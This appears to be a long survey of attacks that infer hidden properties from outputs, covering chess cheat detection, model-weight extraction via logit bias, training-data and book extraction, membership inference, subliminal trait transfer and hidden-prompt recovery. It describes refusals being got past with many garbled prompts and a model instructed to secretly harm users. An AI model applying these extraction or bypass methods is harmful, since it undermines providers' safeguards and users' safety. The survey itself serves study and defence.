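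An observer can identify a chess player from their moves without knowing how the player chooses them. Omi and colleagues can describe a player's tendencies, such as how much danger the player creates for the opposing king, but these don't show which lines the player considered or why the player rejected them. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of games needed to imitate an individual from 5,000 to 20, but raised the share of moves predicted only from 51.4% to 53.2%.

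### Detecting help from an engine

Chess officials have reason to infer from a player's moves how they were chosen, because some players cheat by consulting engines such as Stockfish. Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules, according to *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026). That figure doesn't show how many cheats the site misses or how many honest players it bans.

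The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a method developed by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan. As Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, describe it, the method estimates how likely a player of a given strength is to find the engine's first choice in each position. It then compares the number of matches with the number expected:

z = (Σ mᵢ − Σ rᵢ) / √(Σ rᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

Here mᵢ is 1 if the player's move in position i matches the engine's first choice and 0 if it doesn't, and rᵢ is the estimated probability of a match. If a player makes 200 moves with a 50% chance of matching on each, the expected number of matches is 100. Officials flag a player at a z of about 4, which would take 129 matches. If z follows a normal distribution, an honest player will reach 4 by luck about once in 30,000 tries. Officials who checked 100,000 honest players would flag about three.

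The total ignores where the matches occurred. A player who found the engine's move in twenty easy positions and missed it in twenty hard ones would have the same z as one who did the reverse in the same forty positions. Turk and Polson therefore look at the order as well. One of their measures is

A = ½ Σ qₜ(cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)

where qₜ is the quality of move t and cₜ is the difficulty of the position. A is large when the best moves come just after the hardest positions, which they take as a sign that the player has stopped to consult an engine. They combine six measures of this kind into a running score that starts at 1, tends to fall while the games look honest and rises when they don't. A player is flagged at 100. In theory, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever getting there, however many games the officials check.

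Turk and Polson tested this on simulated players in matches of up to 60 games. They flagged none of the 400 honest players and caught 98% of blatant cheats, half of them within about 14 games. They also caught 46% of moderate cheats, but subtle ones were almost undetectable. Single games revealed little, because even with blatant cheating, the score ranked an assisted game more suspicious than an honest one only 71% of the time.

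These error rates may not hold for real players. Turk and Polson simulated cheaters whose play improves one move after a position becomes difficult, which is the pattern that A measures. A person who asks for help with the difficult move itself might not produce that pattern. Turk and Polson used simulations because confirmed cases are scarce and people dispute who cheated, which also makes any detector's error rates hard to measure.

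### How far chess results apply elsewhere

Officials looking for engine use can run Stockfish, and the few other engines a cheat is likely to use, on the positions from a game and count how many moves match. The identification studies likewise had known games from every candidate. An adversary studying a secret model has no copy to compare it with, although they may have a public model that it came from.

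Both players can also see the whole board, and an engine can score every move a player could have made instead. A language model's answer may depend on a hidden system prompt, and nobody can list all the answers it might have given, let alone rank them. But a paragraph of text contains many more choices than a chess move, so a single answer could reveal more about the model than a whole game reveals about a player.

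Copying is also easier in chess. The rules are public, and anyone can generate new positions. Ruoss and colleagues could collect 15.3 billion scores because they ran Stockfish on their own machines, where nobody could charge them per query or close their account.

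## Experiments that recover a model's parameters from its outputs

Even when a company charges for every query, an attacker can copy its model for little money if the answers include precise scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang et al., 2016) demonstrated this on two commercial prediction services, BigML and Amazon.

One attack recovers the parameters of a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total to a probability. Suppose a lender's model has two inputs and reports a 27% chance of default when both are 0. The natural logarithm of the odds (27 to 73) is about −1, so the constant is −1. Setting only the first input to 1 raises the probability to 73%, with log-odds of 1, so the first weight is 2. Setting only the second input to 1 gives 12%, with log-odds of −2, so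 the second weight is −1. Three queries are enough to recover all three parameters, and a model with 100 inputs would take 101 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues also recovered decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. When a service returned only a label, such as "approve", they had to train an imitation model on the labels, which worked less well.

### Exact recovery of small networks

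Recovering a neural network's weights takes more work. The attacks exploit ReLUs, common units that output zero unless their weighted input is positive. As an adversary gradually changes an input, the network's output changes at a steady rate until some unit switches on or off, and then the rate jumps. Each jump marks a point on the boundary between inputs that turn the unit on and inputs that turn it off. With enough points, the adversary can reconstruct the boundary, which gives the unit's weights apart from their scale and sign. The scale doesn't matter, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it. The adversary then works out the sign and moves on to the next layer.

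The early versions of this attack, from 2020 onward, needed the network's raw scores. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) showed how to recover the parameters from labels alone, such as "dog" or "cat", and reports extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. However, the running time of that method could grow exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) gave a method that runs in polynomial time in theory, but finding the signs still took so many queries that its tests on trained networks relied on access to the networks' internals.

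*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) found the signs by reusing points the attack had already collected. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, this gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 units tested. The researchers then ran the whole attack, using labels alone, on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random-noise inputs, but the figure might differ for real pictures.

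These networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units, and each had about 14,000 parameters if it took full 784-pixel images. Ito and colleagues also assumed that the adversary knew the architecture and could send any numbers as input, and that the network calculated with high precision. Other networks remain difficult to recover even when the adversary has some access to their internals. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) describes an attack that used the hidden activations and some of the actual parameters of two image classifiers, but the reconstructions agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

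Language models violate most of the method's assumptions. Their inputs are discrete tokens, so an adversary can't change one slightly and watch for a jump. They are also far larger, and their attention layers and other components don't fit the method. In 2024, two groups of researchers avoided these problems by starting from the last layer.

### The last layer of a language model

A language model's last layer takes a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and turns it into one logit per token. It does this by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix:

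z = Mh

Here h is the hidden vector, M is the matrix and z is the list of logits. M has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in h. The length of h, called the hidden size, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens or more. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to recover the hidden size and then M.

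Suppose a model has five tokens and a hidden size of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4), and the adversary sees only the logits in the last three columns:

| Token | Row of M | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| safe | (0, 2) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| old | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| new | (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| long | (1, −2) | 0 | −5 | −5 |

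The third list of logits is the sum of the first two. A fourth prompt would also give some mixture of the first two lists, perhaps three times the first minus half the second, because every list comes from only two hidden numbers. With a hidden size of three, the third list would almost certainly not have been a mixture of the first two. An adversary can therefore find the hidden size by collecting lists until each new one is a mixture of the earlier ones.

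Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which the lists vary and measures the variation along each. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the variation dropped sharply after 2,047 directions. The estimated hidden size was within one of the true value for five of the six open models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

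The same lists of logits also reveal M, up to a change of coordinates. In the example, the adversary can use the columns for prompts 1 and 2 as their own version of the matrix. The row for "closed" is then (4, 2) instead of (2, 0). The logits for prompt 3 are the sum of the two columns, so its hidden vector in these coordinates is (1, 1). The logit for "closed" is therefore 4 + 2 = 6, the same as the true matrix gives (2 × 3 + 0 × 4).

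In general, for any invertible matrix G,

Mh = (MG)(G⁻¹h)

so the logits can't distinguish M and h from MG and G⁻¹h. This is the same kind of symmetry that attention layers have, with changes to the earlier layers cancelling the change to M. Carlini and colleagues proved that this makes it impossible to recover M exactly from a typical transformer, however many queries the adversary sends.

### Getting the logits and paying for them

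OpenAI's API didn't return complete lists of logits. It returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and a log-probability is the logit minus a number that is the same for every token. But customers could also add a number of up to 100, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding 100 to four unlikely tokens pushed them into the top five alongside the model's usual favorite. Carlini and colleagues could then compare each with the favorite:

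zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − 100

Here R is the favorite, i is one of the four other tokens, and y is the log-probability that the API returned. Each query reveals four logits relative to the favorite's, so getting all the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models. Recovering the full matrix cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. OpenAI helped them check that the results nearly matched the real weights after a change of coordinates. The hidden sizes were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI had not previously confirmed.

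Carlini and colleagues found the hidden sizes of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, a more capable model, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full matrices would cost less than $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't do so. OpenAI asked them not to publish the hidden sizes.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently and did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their measurements showed a drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only push the measurement up. Known models of that width mostly have about 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo might use about that many for each token. It could have had many more in total, since some models use only part of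 their weights at a time.

An adversary can in principle narrow down the coordinates further. Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the last layer, which puts all hidden vectors on a sphere, and M stretches that sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. Fitting the ellipse would leave only a rotation or reflection unknown. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) fitted the ellipse for a model with a million parameters. They estimated that collecting enough outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo would cost over $150,000. By what they warn is a rough extrapolation, the calculation alone would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical model with 70 billion parameters.

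For most models, even a perfect copy of M would contain only a small share of the weights. In LLaMA 65B, it would contain about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. M can't generate text on its own, because earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover those layers, and thought that learning the last one had no immediate practical consequences. The attack doesn't recover training documents or show how OpenAI trained the model. A rival who wanted a copy would do better to train one on the model's answers.

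### Recognizing a model and its updates

The last layer is more useful for telling models apart. In the five-token example, every list of logits lies on one plane in five-dimensional space, and a model with a different M would almost certainly have a different plane. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m lay in that checkpoint's space but not in the spaces of the checkpoints before and after it. An investigator with one complete output and API access to a set of candidate models could work out which model produced the output, even without knowing the prompt.

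An outsider who checks a service regularly could also learn what kind of change the company has made. If the logits change but stay in the same space, M is probably the same, and the company may have rewritten the model's hidden instructions or retrained only some layers. If the space changes, the company has probably retrained the whole model. A limited kind of change would suggest LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute and adds a small correction to the weights, though Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for this to future work.

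Knowing the space also reduces the number of queries needed to collect later outputs. In the example, the logits for "closed" and "safe" are enough to calculate the other three. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a complete list would take about 800 queries for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, compared with 20,000 or more without this shortcut.

### What providers restricted, and what users lost

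Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. By July 2026, most commercial providers had withdrawn logit bias and were returning a log-probability only for the chosen token, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

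Withdrawing logit bias would take away a feature that customers use to ban unwanted words, keep answers to a required format and imitate some effects of fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve only the first use. Carlini and colleagues suggested letting customers use either logit bias or log-probabilities, but not both in the same query, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had made a similar compromise in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeats the prompt. Combining them had given customers the probability the model assigned to each token of their own text.

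Removing log-probabilities makes it harder for customers to notice that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that sends the letter "x" and compares the average log-probabilities of the reply's first token at different times. On open models, the test could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, while a less sensitive test that compares only text would cost $146.

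A provider could also mislead an adversary about the model's hidden size. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, whose hidden size is 768, appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding extra columns to M and feeding them random noise. If the values in the extra columns are small enough, they barely affect the model's answers.

### What current services still reveal

Published accounts differ on how widely today's APIs offer log-probabilities and how many they return. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, and only for a handful of models. Two months later, Chauvin and colleagues reported that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. These included all of xAI's available models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. That range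 is close to Nie and colleagues' figure of 5 or 20, but it doesn't match Ellis and colleagues' account, in which APIs return a single log-probability.

Access to logit bias matters more for this attack than the number of log-probabilities an API returns. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API still offered logit bias in June 2025, along with the log-probability of the most likely token. An adversary could find any other token's score by searching for the smallest bias that made the model choose that token. The adversary could therefore still recover the hidden size and last layer of models with this access.

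Ellis and colleagues tested what an adversary can do without logit bias, when the API returns only the chosen token's log-probability. Their method, NightVision, sends strange prompts that mix scripts and symbols, so that many different next tokens are likely enough to be sampled. It repeats each prompt up to a million times, until a large set of tokens has appeared after most of the prompts. The log-probabilities of those tokens fill in a table like the one above. NightVision then estimates the number of layers and the total parameter count from how long the model takes to respond to long prompts.

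Across 32 open models, the estimated hidden size was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden size, 25% for the number of layers and 65% for the parameter count. The method typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost at least $1.2 million at the $3 per million input tokens that Chauvin and colleagues give for GPT-4.1. Ellis and colleagues ran the models themselves, so they didn't face a commercial service's query limits or unpredictable delays.

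Even if a service returns only text, an adversary can estimate a model's size from how well the model answers factual questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,300 such questions, some as obscure as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model can't work out these facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights, and larger models can store more. Across 93 open models of known size, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score.

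Li used this relationship to estimate that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 about 3.5 trillion. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is wide, from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above about a trillion rest on only two open models, neither with more than 1.6 trillion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can check them. Training also affects the scores. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, with 70 billion parameters, scored like a model with about 490 billion, while Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion, scored like one with 18 billion.

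Models that often decline to answer look smaller than they are. Li's estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which refused more questions, but Li doesn't think the model shrank.

Wrong answers can also show how models are related, because two models built from the same weights often produce the same false answer to an obscure question. Successive versions of GPT-5 rarely shared false answers, which Li takes as a sign that OpenAI retrained the model for each release instead of adjusting the previous one.

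## Experiments that infer training data and training method from outputs

A model that reproduces several pages of a novel almost word for word must have been trained on those pages, so outputs can reveal some of a model's training data. They can also show which model wrote a text, but they reveal much less about how the developer trained that model.

### Text that models memorize

A model has memorized a text if its weights encode that particular text, and extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. In the usual test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

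Companies rarely publish the training data of their commercial models, so an outsider has to show both that the model reproduced a text and that the text was in the data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues set out a standard for this in 2021. The output has to match a real document so closely, and at such length, that memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary could extract gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia, LLaMA and ChatGPT. ChatGPT normally recited little of its training data, but an unusual prompt made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce training data 150 times as often. The researchers couldn't look at OpenAI's data, so they compared the outputs with a collection of text that developers had probably used and required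 exact matches of at least 50 tokens, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 particular books 14 open models had memorized. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each point they took 50 tokens as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

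p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first correct token, p₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A passage counted as memorized if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model that gave each correct token a 50% chance would reproduce the passage about once in a quadrillion tries.

Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it generated an almost perfect copy of the whole book.

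Commercial services don't let customers calculate p, and they train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had tried many garbled versions of the first request, 258 for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1 in the case of *Harry Potter*. The best runs on that book went as follows:

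| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the follow-up requests | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 821 words |

The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. *Harry Potter* was unusually easy to recover. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

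Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. GPT-4.1 produced scenes with the plot and characters of *A Game of Thrones* in different words, so these scored zero. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data. None of the models could continue it.

A text may have been in the training data even if researchers can't extract it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue, and it may have memorized more. A recited passage also doesn't show where the developer got it, since a chapter might have come from a pirated book or from fans quoting it online.

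The method also works best on text the adversary already has. If a model outputs what looks like a private contract, an adversary without a copy may not be able to tell whether the model reproduced it from its training data or made it up.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

An adversary may want to know whether a particular text, such as one patient's letter, was in the training data, even if the model can't recite it. Membership inference tests for this by relying on the fact that models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than other text.

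A standard legal notice is easy to predict whether or not a model was trained on it, so a high probability alone doesn't show that a text was in the training data. The strongest tests therefore use reference models, some trained with the text and some without. Suppose the reference models trained on a particular letter give its tokens an average probability of 42%, and the others give 40%. If the model being tested gives 42%, it was more likely trained on the letter.

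Training many reference models takes a lot of compute, so earlier studies of large language models mostly used weaker tests, some of which did little better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest tests to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens.

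The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. If the scores for training texts and outside texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 1% of outside texts would catch about 6% of training texts.

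An adversary attacking a commercial model would probably do worse. They would need reference models trained with roughly the same method and data, which are the secrets they are trying to learn. They would also need the service to return the probability the model assigns to a text of their choosing.

Weak evidence about single documents could still add up. Someone who wants to know whether a developer trained on a newspaper's archive could combine the scores of thousands of articles, much as the chess studies combined many moves to identify a player. But they would need similar articles for comparison that they knew the developer hadn't used. If those were all more recent, the test might only detect the difference in age.

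### Estimating the mixture of data

Developers may reveal the rough mixture of their training data by publishing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common kind starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair in a sample of text. Its file lists the merges in order, which shows which pairs were more common in the sample.

Suppose "th" makes up 10 in every 1,000 pairs in English prose and 2 in computer code, while "()" makes up 1 in prose and 8 in code. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then "th" was at least as common in the sample as "()". With p as the share of prose,

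10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ p + 8(1 − p)

so at least 40% of the sample was prose. A real tokenizer has thousands of merges, and each one narrows the possible mixtures a little more.

*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) reports that this approach precisely recovered the proportions for tokenizers the researchers had built from known mixtures. They then used it on published tokenizers and estimated that 39% of the data used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data used to train the tokenizers of GPT-3.5 and Claude was code.

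These percentages describe the sample used to build the tokenizer, and the developer may have trained the model on a different mixture. The percentages also come from the tokenizer file rather than the model's answers, so a company can't protect them by guarding its servers once it has published the tokenizer.

### Which model wrote a text

Language models have recognizable writing habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to tell their answers apart. Because the prompts were the same, the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognizing the topic. It was highly accurate for many combinations of models, and with chatbots it did better than chance from only the first few tokens of an answer.

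A model's writing style also carries over between topics. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024), a classifier trained on one model's writing did better on that model's texts about new topics than on a different model's texts about the original topic. Models in the same family, from the same developer, often had similar styles.

As in the chess studies, the adversary needs samples from every candidate. A classifier trained without samples from a company's secret model can at best show that a text resembles the output of a model whose samples it was trained on. If two models write alike, one developer may have trained on the other's outputs, or both may have started from the same public model or bought training examples from the same supplier.

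### How the developer trained and set up the model

An adversary with a copy of the model can easily work out some settings. In the bridge example, the logits were 4 for "closed" and 2 for "safe". Suppose a service runs the same model at an unknown temperature and answers "closed" 63% of the time and "safe" 23% of the time. The natural logarithm of 63/23 is about 1, which is half the difference between the two logits, so the temperature is 2.

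Someone without a copy of the model can't determine its temperature from how often it gives each answer. A model running at a temperature of 2 would give the same answers equally often as a different model with logits half as large running at a temperature of 1.

Changes in a model's logits or its false answers can also hint at whether the developer retrained it or just adjusted it, but these clues distinguish only broad kinds of training.

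None of these experiments recovered a full training method, which would include the objectives, the order of the data, the rate at which the weights changed, and how the developer graded answers in post-training. Thudi and colleagues showed that even the finished weights may be compatible with more than one training history.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Outputs can carry traces of their origin that affect another model even when people can't see them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case of this that they called subliminal learning, and they published their results in *Nature* in 2026.

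In one experiment, researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers. Then they fine-tuned a student model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it to name its favorite animal.

The teacher and student both started as GPT-4.1. EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a news agency report on the study, says the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. Harmful traits also passed on. Students of badly behaved teachers encouraged crime and violence, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

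A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Both weights start at 1. The model's score for a certain number is a + b, and its preference for owls is a. Training that strengthens the teacher's preference for owls raises a to 1.2, which also raises its number score from 2 to 2.2. The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. The simplest adjustment raises both weights equally, to 1.1, so the student's preference for owls also rises from 1 to 1.1.

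A student with a different internal arrangement might have a number score of 2 + b − a. Training it to reach 2.2 raises b to 1.1 and lowers a to 0.9, which weakens its preference for owls.

The general argument has the same form. Let δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs shift by Jδ. A student with the same starting weights has the same J, and one training step toward those outputs moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

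δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

This is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. If the teacher's change was a small training step toward some trait, a small enough training step can't move the student away from that trait, whatever the training examples are about. If Jδ is zero, the outputs show no trace of the change and the student learns nothing from it. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

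Real training takes many steps, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't guarantee that later steps still point the right way once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora tested this in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), using a small network that reads handwritten digits and has ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, then trained a student on pictures of random noise to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

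The student identified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. About 78% of its training steps pointed at least slightly toward reading digits better. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well but got only 10% of the digits right. This is good evidence that the removed part caused the improvement in this network, though a language model may behave differently.

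### What later experiments changed

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open models. They trained each student on 10,000 lists and compared it with one trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. The main result held for Qwen2.5-7B, but its size depended heavily on the trait and the model. Qwen students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favored him, up from 0.06%. For elephants, dogs and tigers, the preference went down. Ministral 8B, a third model, showed almost no effect.

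Chess moves also transmitted the preferences, though more weakly than numbers did. The teachers continued openings from real games, and most of their continuations included at least one illegal move, which may have weakened the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning comes from fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts the change in the weights to a small number of independent directions, called the rank. They found the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights without this restriction.

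The student's new preference could also depend on an irrelevant instruction. One student was trained on its numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but only 1% under a prompt that called it Qwen. An adversary who tests a student under the wrong prompt could therefore miss the trait.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that LoRA causes subliminal learning. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat 87% of the time, while a student whose weights could all change did so 3% of the time. But penalties that kept the weights small had a similar effect to a low rank, and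 training all the weights could also transfer the preference if there was far more data.

Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer was stronger in some related experiments where the teacher writes ordinary text, but the filters in those experiments seem to have missed subtle clues in the wording.

### Who can read the trace

In the toy model, an observer who sees the number score rise from 2 to 2.2 can't tell whether a or b rose. The student can still be trained to match the score without that information. Because it has the same two weights, this training raises both, and part of that increase strengthens its preference for owls. To interpret the change, the observer would need to know how the original model's outputs depend on its weights and which changes were likely.

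The numbers look much the same whichever teacher model produced them. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-preferring teacher's lists from an ordinary teacher's, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) found that the numbers that best shifted a model's favorite animal varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed. There is therefore no fixed code in which certain numbers mean "panda".

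*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the training examples destroyed the signal. This suggests that the trait isn't part of the text's meaning.

An observer with the right model can do much better. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used a base model, meaning one that has been through pre-training but not post-training. He placed a short description of an owl-loving assistant before each list of numbers and calculated how probable the base model found the list. He then did the same with a description of an assistant that loved trains, and compared the two:

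Λ = log P(list | loves owls) − log P(list | loves trains)

A single list gave an AUC of 0.62, and summing Λ over 30 lists raised it to 0.96. When Amram directly asked models which assistant had written the lists, GPT-4.1 reached 0.68 and the model that had written them reached 0.61.

The same method worked on ordinary advice. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully, and he removed any answer that looked suspicious. Given 30 answers, the base model could tell whether they came from this model or from one without the instruction, with an AUC of 0.94. Models that he asked directly did no better than chance. A base model from another developer did nearly as well on this test, so an adversary may not need the exact model that the developer started from.

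The adversary needs a good guess about what to look for. When Amram compared lists from a model with a hidden instruction to love owls with lists from a model that had no hidden instruction, the AUC fell to 0.70. His method could tell a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship in advice, but not in lists of numbers.

The guess is sometimes unnecessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for the prompt that would make a set of outputs most probable. From the owl data, the search recovered a prompt about being passionately in love with owls, which is close in meaning to the real one. Other search methods did worse on the same data, and one produced a prompt about a fan of "Bumblebee like birds".

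An adversary can also look for a teacher's trait by training a student on the teacher's outputs and asking about the student's preferences, but the answers can mislead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students' preferences for similar traits also rose, often by more than their preference for the teacher's actual trait. An adversary might correctly conclude that the teacher favored some kind of bird but pick the wrong kind.

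The student's weights can be more informative than its answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) looked for hidden traits in the part of an image generator that reads the user's prompt, by comparing the changes in its weights with 12,688 English words. For 14 of 15 students that had acquired a favorite color, that color ranked first, although none of the generated pictures showed the preference. An adversary can do this with a student they trained themselves, without access to the teacher's weights. They would learn what the teacher favored, but not whether its developer had produced that preference by fine-tuning or written it into a prompt.

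## Experiments that recover hidden instructions and hidden reasoning

A system prompt can give a model a new task or new rules without further training. An operator with a good prompt may want to hide it from competitors, who could use it with the same model to build much the same product. Providers also hide the reasoning trace, which the model writes before it answers.

They do this mainly to stop rivals from training on the traces, but a trace can also contain things that users shouldn't see. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for carmakers. The answer was harmless, but the hidden trace described the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

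Users typically see a summary instead of the trace. The model may still need its earlier reasoning when the conversation continues, and storing every customer's traces would cost the provider money. Many providers therefore send the trace to the customer as a block of encrypted text, which the customer's software returns with the next request. The customer can't read the block, and the provider can detect any change to it.

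### Inferring a prompt from probabilities

A model's next-token probabilities depend on all the text in its context, including instructions the user can't see. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long this influence lasts by replacing one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym. Later in the passages, the replacement had almost no effect on the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, but it still changed those of unlikely tokens.

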